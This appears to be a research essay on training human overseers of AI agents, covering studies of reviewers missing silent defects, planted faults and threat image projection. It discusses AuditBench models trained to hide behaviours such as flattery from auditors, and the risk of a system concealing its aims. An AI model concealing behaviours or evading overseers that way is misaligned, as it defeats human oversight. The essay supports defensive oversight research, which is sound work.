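Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Each person did three tasks, saw the results and then did three more. In each set, the agent's code was correct on one task, failed the automatic checks on another, and had a silent defect on the third, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

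Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The researchers varied which tasks came first, so easier tasks in the second round do not explain the rise. Seeing the results may have taught people to check more carefully, but they had also had more practice with the software, and no group went without results. Each person had only one silent defect per round, so the experiment also can't show whether people would have continued to improve.

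Their confidence did not become more accurate. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a silent defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed between rounds (4.17 and 4.09). Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, though finding and repairing a defect takes time.

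Alertness may also fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. These samples are small. The results suggest that one obvious failure makes people suspicious for a short time but doesn't teach them what to look for.

The other study did have a comparison group. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers to look at 17 pairs of short texts and say which text in each pair a person had written. They randomly assigned some participants to see the right answer after every pair and the others to see their results only at the end.

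| Result | Answer after every pair | Results only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| Change over the session | Improved | No significant change |
| Accuracy when most confident | High | Below chance |

This is good evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar skill from brief feedback, even when nobody tells them which cues to use. Without feedback, some participants had a wrong idea of what AI writing looks like and kept applying it. However, recognising who wrote a text is easier to turn into a drill than judging whether work is correct. All the AI texts came from one version of one model, so their style may have been unusually regular. Neither study retested people weeks later.

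Milička and colleagues gave feedback within seconds, but an overseer's feedback may arrive after many decisions. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies delayed feedback using games in which several AI advisers make suggestions. After each game, players had to say which advisers had misled them and when. A practice case can avoid this guesswork by giving the correct answer for each decision separately.

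Overseers could also practise judging how confident to be. In the first phase of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants gave the probability that each of 100 pictured cells was of a certain type and saw the true type after each answer. After every 50 pictures, they also saw how the accuracy of their probabilities would affect their chance of winning $4. The exercise teaches people to classify cells rather than check an AI system's work, but an instructor could ask overseers for probabilities in the same way.

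### What frameworks and the law ask of overseers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an overseer needs to be effective. The signs of a problem must be available, and the overseer must notice and correctly interpret them. To act on them, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, an accurate picture of the situation, and good coordination with colleagues. The intervention must also be possible in the time available.

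Practice can improve some of these things, especially noticing and interpreting. It can't help if the software hides the relevant log, or if a manager punishes anyone who delays a project. Gaube and colleagues warn that targets which reward quick approval can undermine careful review, and that an organisation may blame an overseer for a failure the overseer had no power to prevent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. It also proposes training people to recognise when their attention is slipping, and scheduling shifts so that they can rest.

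The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Under Article 14, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would not automatically cover someone who reviews an AI company's own research agents.

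The Act does not set a test that overseers must pass. Gaube's team note that regulators will struggle to check whether oversight meets the legal requirements, because the criteria are hard to measure. An organisation could therefore point to a training course and a job title without knowing whether its overseers can find a fault.

Experience with AI tools probably can't replace such a test. In the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with AI agents and how many silent defects they fixed. Programming skill did seem to matter. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. The groups were small and people rated their own skill, but the result suggests choosing overseers who know the work they are checking, then testing them on cases with known answers.

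## Specifying and testing a training environment for AI overseers

Research on pilots and doctors supports seven requirements for training AI overseers. Trainers could meet some of them today, but others depend on examples that nobody has.

| Requirement | Finding behind it | Can trainers meet it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with known answers | Doctors learning to insert central lines could practise to a fixed standard because assessors could tell right from wrong | Yes for planted faults, no for natural hidden ones |
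| Cues that match real systems | American Airlines' upset exercise may have given pilots false ideas about wakes and rudders | Partly, because there are few natural faults to compare with |
| Varied, unannounced faults | Nine of 10 pilots with varied practice landed safely after an unfamiliar pair of faults, compared with two of 10 others | Yes, for known types of fault |
| Mostly sound cases | Emergency physicians who played a triage game transferred more patients with minor injuries as well as severe ones | Yes, but trainees then see few faults per hour |
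| Prompt debriefs | Debriefs improved performance across 46 samples | Yes |
| Refreshers | Hospital staff who practised chest compressions monthly did far better than those who practised yearly | Yes, though the best interval is unknown |
| New cases as systems change | Airlines drilled stalls at medium heights while accidents were happening elsewhere | Partly, because somebody has to discover a new fault first |

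### Cases with known answers

A trainer who wants models with hidden faults no longer has to build them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers used two methods to teach the behaviours, then trained the models not to disclose them. Before that later training, the models often disclosed their behaviours when asked.

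The researchers tested the models on AI agents rather than people. Each agent questioned a model, then made 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. Agents with ordinary chat access succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%. Hidden behaviour was easier to find in models that had learned it from documents describing it than in models that had learned it from example conversations.

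An instructor could use these results to arrange cases from easy to hard, as Sherlock's designers did with electronic faults. People may find different cases hard, so the instructor should try the order on a few experienced auditors first.

The agents sometimes had useful evidence but failed to work out what it meant. An instructor could turn this into a short exercise by giving trainees a tool's output and asking which behaviour would explain it.

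Training can give a model faults its builders never intended, so an answer key that lists only the planted fault may be incomplete. If a trainee reports a different fault, the instructor should check whether it is real before marking it as a false alarm.

### Preparing for a failure nobody has seen

Pilots can train on recordings of real stalls, but overseers cannot train on real examples of the failure they most need to catch, such as a highly capable system that hides its aims from every auditor. If a system had succeeded at this, nobody would have detected it, so it could not be included in the course.

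Similarly, some airport security staff may never see a real threat in their careers, and a home-made bomb can take almost any form. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether novices could prepare by studying harmless objects instead. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to learn to identify X-ray images of threats, safe items or a mixture. Everyone then judged whether bags were safe or dangerous, and none of the threats in the bags had appeared in training.

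People who had studied only safe items were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than people who had studied only threats. The researchers measured this with d′, which is zero for someone who is guessing. On bags with at most one safe item that had appeared in training, the safe-item group scored 1.34 and the threat group 0.81. The mixed group also beat the threat group.

This suggests overseers should study sound work closely enough to notice departures from it. A course could include ordinary records that look odd but have good explanations, such as a log of an agent deleting files it had created.

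That only partly answers the objection. The threats were new examples of familiar things such as guns and knives, and half the bags contained a threat. A system that hid a fault inside normal-looking work might leave overseers nothing odd to notice. Training can prepare overseers for some unfamiliar failures, but a good score on planted faults can't show that they would catch the worst failure.

### Planted faults may be too easy or too strange

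Another objection is that planted faults may differ from natural ones in important ways. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports evidence for this from 33 models with planted faults. The researchers compared each model's internal activity before and after the training that planted the fault. An AI investigator could often identify the purpose of the training from the difference, even when the models were processing unrelated text. More varied, realistic training would probably leave weaker traces.

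In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes, in 61 models. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that inspect a model's workings still detected the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed it into the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards.

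Planting a fault can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that showed the same cake-baking quirk about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. A trainee could pick out the damaged model by its repetition without learning anything about its false beliefs.

Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model shows the fault when it should, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise behaves like the original. They found that models stayed closer to the original when trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers than when trained to copy examples. Averaging the altered model's internal settings with the original's also reduced unintended changes, though too much averaging can remove the fault.

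Wang and colleagues also planted more realistic faults, such as a tendency to recommend lower doses for Asian patients. To check that the relevant detail triggered the bias, they changed only that detail in some medical cases. An instructor could give trainees pairs of cases like these and ask whether the difference in treatment is justified.

These methods make planted faults less artificial, but a model that resembles the original may still not resemble one with a natural fault. The experiments also tested software that inspects models' internal workings, so they may not predict what people notice when reading transcripts. A cautious trainer would plant each fault in several ways and include models with harmless changes, so that trainees can't pass just by spotting an altered model.

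### When the warning software is wrong

Overseers may also rely on software that flags suspicious actions, so the course should include failures of that software. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automatic alarm and fault-diagnosis system. During training, some experienced faults that the system missed, while the others were only told that it might fail.

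People who had experienced missed faults relied less on the alarm and were less likely to overlook a fault when the alarm stayed silent. But they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. A course for overseers should therefore include both missed faults and convincing but false explanations.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training does not prevent people from relying too heavily on automated advice. Bahner's experiment suggests that experiencing a particular failure can help, but an organisation should still have somebody check important decisions without seeing the software's advice.

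### What a flag means when faults are rare

Most of the records an overseer reviews on the job will probably be sound. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 records, catches 80% of the faulty ones and flags 5% of the sound ones.

| Share of records that are faulty | Faulty records flagged | Sound records flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
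| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row. But someone who trained on a set where half the records were faulty would be used to being right almost every time they raised a flag. At work, with 1% of records faulty, about six in seven of their flags would be wrong. They might lose confidence and stop flagging doubtful cases, or their colleagues might stop taking the flags seriously.

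Catching more faults would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If 1% of records were faulty, an overseer who caught every fault but also flagged 5% of sound records would be right in only 17% of flags. An overseer who caught 80% of faults would have to cut wrong flags from 5% to about 0.8% of sound records to be right half the time. A course therefore needs plenty of sound cases, and its instructors should score false alarms as well as missed faults.

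A low rate of correct flags may be acceptable if each flag is quick to check. At ten minutes each, the 575 flags in the bottom row would take about 96 hours to check and would expose 80 faults. The same overseer would be much less useful if every flag stopped an expensive project for a day. Trainees should therefore practise asking for a closer look as well as stopping the work.

### Why people miss rare targets

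People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Targets are even rarer in some real searches. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

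*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

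Rarity has not increased misses in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. These studies involved searching images, and overseers reading an agent's records may behave differently. If overseers also miss more faults when faults are rare, teaching them more signs of a fault will not be enough, because they may see the signs and still hesitate to report them.

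Researchers have found this hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study of seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airport security staff get something similar during ordinary work. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictional. The system also records how many each screener catches. Under European rules, screeners at many airports who fall below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

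*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 10% of the ordinary images contained one. When the researchers added 50 images with known targets and gave feedback on those, students found more of the targets in the ordinary images. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

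The benefit did not extend to targets that the researchers never planted. In the next experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os, and the reverse was true when all were Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers planted most often but did not examine more shapes overall, which may explain why the benefit was limited.

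Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, so the benefit may fade if the planting stops. Trainers would need to keep planting faults in overseers' ordinary work, including every type they know about. If all the planted faults were sabotage, overseers might get better at finding sabotage but overlook honest mistakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, which is another reason for caution.

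Planted cases also have to look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon apparently passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when threats were added to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when they were added to bags.

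Screeners who learn to look for these flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons. An organisation that plants faults in agents' records should ask experienced overseers which records look artificial and why, then fix or discard those records. The planted actions must never run on a live system, even if the overseer approves them.

### When to debrief and how often to practise

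Immediate feedback can cause problems when most practice cases are sound. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every image. Most of that feedback confirmed that the image contained no target, which probably reinforced the habit of saying no. Feedback at the end of a block of images did not seem to have this effect, but the evidence for that came from a single publication.

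A course could therefore use two kinds of session. While trainees are learning to recognise a fault, perhaps half the cases should contain one, with a debrief after every case. Once they know the signs, they could work through longer sets of mostly sound cases, with a debrief at the end of each set. The instructor should tell them roughly how common faults are in real work, so they don't expect the rate from the early sessions to continue.

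The debrief should cover the evidence the trainee gathered as well as the final decision. In the coding experiment described earlier, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed silent defects had usually run tests and inspected the output, but had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the problem. Some also misread the evidence they had. An instructor could ask what result would have changed the trainee's mind, then have the trainee check for it.

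Nobody has measured how quickly overseers lose these skills. The trauma-triage game's effect was strongest in the month after each session, so monthly practice is a reasonable starting point. Planted cases in ordinary work would also show who needs practice sooner.

### When systems change faster than courses

A course may also be out of date before trainees finish it. New AI models may make different mistakes, stop making old ones, or describe their work in ways that make familiar warning signs less useful.

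Replacing a training case is much easier than rebuilding a flight simulator. Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data and methods, so a trainer could train the same behaviours into a newer model. Trainers could also follow the aviation practice of writing new scenarios from recent incident reports. Learning to compare an agent's report with the changes it made should stay useful whichever model wrote the report, while learning to spot a particular suspicious phrase may stop helping once the next version no longer uses it.

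This doesn't fully answer the objection, because trainers can't write cases about a kind of fault that nobody has discovered. Becker's results suggest that practice on known types may not help with other types. An organisation should test its overseers on new cases whenever it adopts a substantially different model, and keep a few old cases in the test. If scores fall only on the new cases, the course probably needs updating, but if they fall on both, the overseers may need a refresher.

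Pilot trainers are beginning to face the same difficulty. In *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) argue that existing courses suit predictable automation, but a cockpit AI system might give advice whose reasons a pilot can't see. They want pilots to practise judging when its recommendations are reliable, saying aloud when its output differs from what they expected, and overriding it when necessary. Regulators have not agreed on a common standard for these skills.

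Ziakkas and colleagues recommend scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer. These could help crews practise talking through their doubts, but an instructor couldn't use them to measure whether a pilot trusts the AI too much or too little. That requires some cases where the AI is known to be right and others where it is known to be wrong. The paper reports no trial of its proposals, so people who train AI overseers cannot yet borrow a tested course from aviation.

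### A test of transfer

To test whether a course works, researchers could randomly assign trainees to simulated practice or to the same number of hours of ordinary review work alongside an experienced colleague. Both groups would then judge the same new cases.

Some of the faulty cases should be new examples of the fault types the simulator group practised. Others should contain different types of fault, made by another team that has not seen the course and uses its own methods. If the same team made every case, trainees might learn to recognise its habits. Testing pilots in the simulator they trained in has the same weakness.

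Suppose the ordinary-work group catches 40% of both kinds of fault, while the simulator group catches 80% of the types it practised and 50% of the other team's types. Simulator practice has raised detection by 40 percentage points on the practised types and 10 points on the other team's types, so a quarter of the gain has carried over. A test that used only the practised types would make the course look much more useful for new problems than it is.

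Even the gain of 10 points might not reflect better judgment. If the ordinary-work group wrongly flags 5% of sound cases, the standard signal detection model predicts that people with the same skill could catch 50% of faults just by flagging cases more readily, which would raise their false alarms to about 8%. To catch 80% of faults that way, they would have to flag about 29% of sound cases. The test therefore needs enough sound cases to detect a rise of a few percentage points in false alarms.

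### How many trainees and how many faults

Detecting a small gain on unfamiliar faults would take many more people than detecting a large gain on familiar ones. Suppose each trainee judges 20 unfamiliar faults, and trainees' true detection rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the average detection rate from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 55 people in each group. Giving each person 100 faults would reduce the group size only to about 40, because much of the variation is between people.

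Even with 55 people per group, the estimate would be rough. If the measured gain were 10 points, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. Even if researchers knew the gain on familiar faults exactly, the share that carried over could be anywhere from less than a tenth to more than two-fifths.

The number of fault types matters too. If the other team contributed 20 examples of one fault, the result would show how well trainees handled that fault, not unfamiliar faults in general. Two or three examples each of eight or ten types would be better, preferably from more than one team.

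Few organisations can spare 110 overseers for a trial. Several could run the same trial together, or recruit programmers and researchers who are about to start reviewing agents' work. An organisation that intends to train everyone could randomly choose who goes first and test both groups before the second group starts training, much as the Scottish maternity trial staggered its courses.

### Comparing practice with experience at work

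An organisation deciding how its new overseers should spend their time should compare simulator training with ordinary work. Comparing it with no training would make almost any course look good, as happened in many studies of medical simulation. The ordinary-work group should review real agents, ask colleagues for advice and receive whatever feedback the job normally provides. If the simulator group does better after the same number of hours, simulation has taught more per hour, at least about the faults tested.

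Researchers could also give the test to people who have overseen AI systems for six months, a year or longer, but trainees who matched their scores would show little about the training unless overseers improve with time on the job. Until someone shows that they do, nobody can calculate a transfer effectiveness ratio for this work.

The final test should take place on the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to learn how people oversee AI at work.

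About three months after the course, researchers could slip faulty records, and sound ones that look suspicious, into both groups' ordinary work. The overseers would have agreed to this in advance but would not know which records were tests. Researchers could check whether each person noticed the fault, gathered the right evidence and acted in time. They should also measure how long the reviews took, since an overseer who catches more faults by spending three times as long on every record may not be able to keep up.
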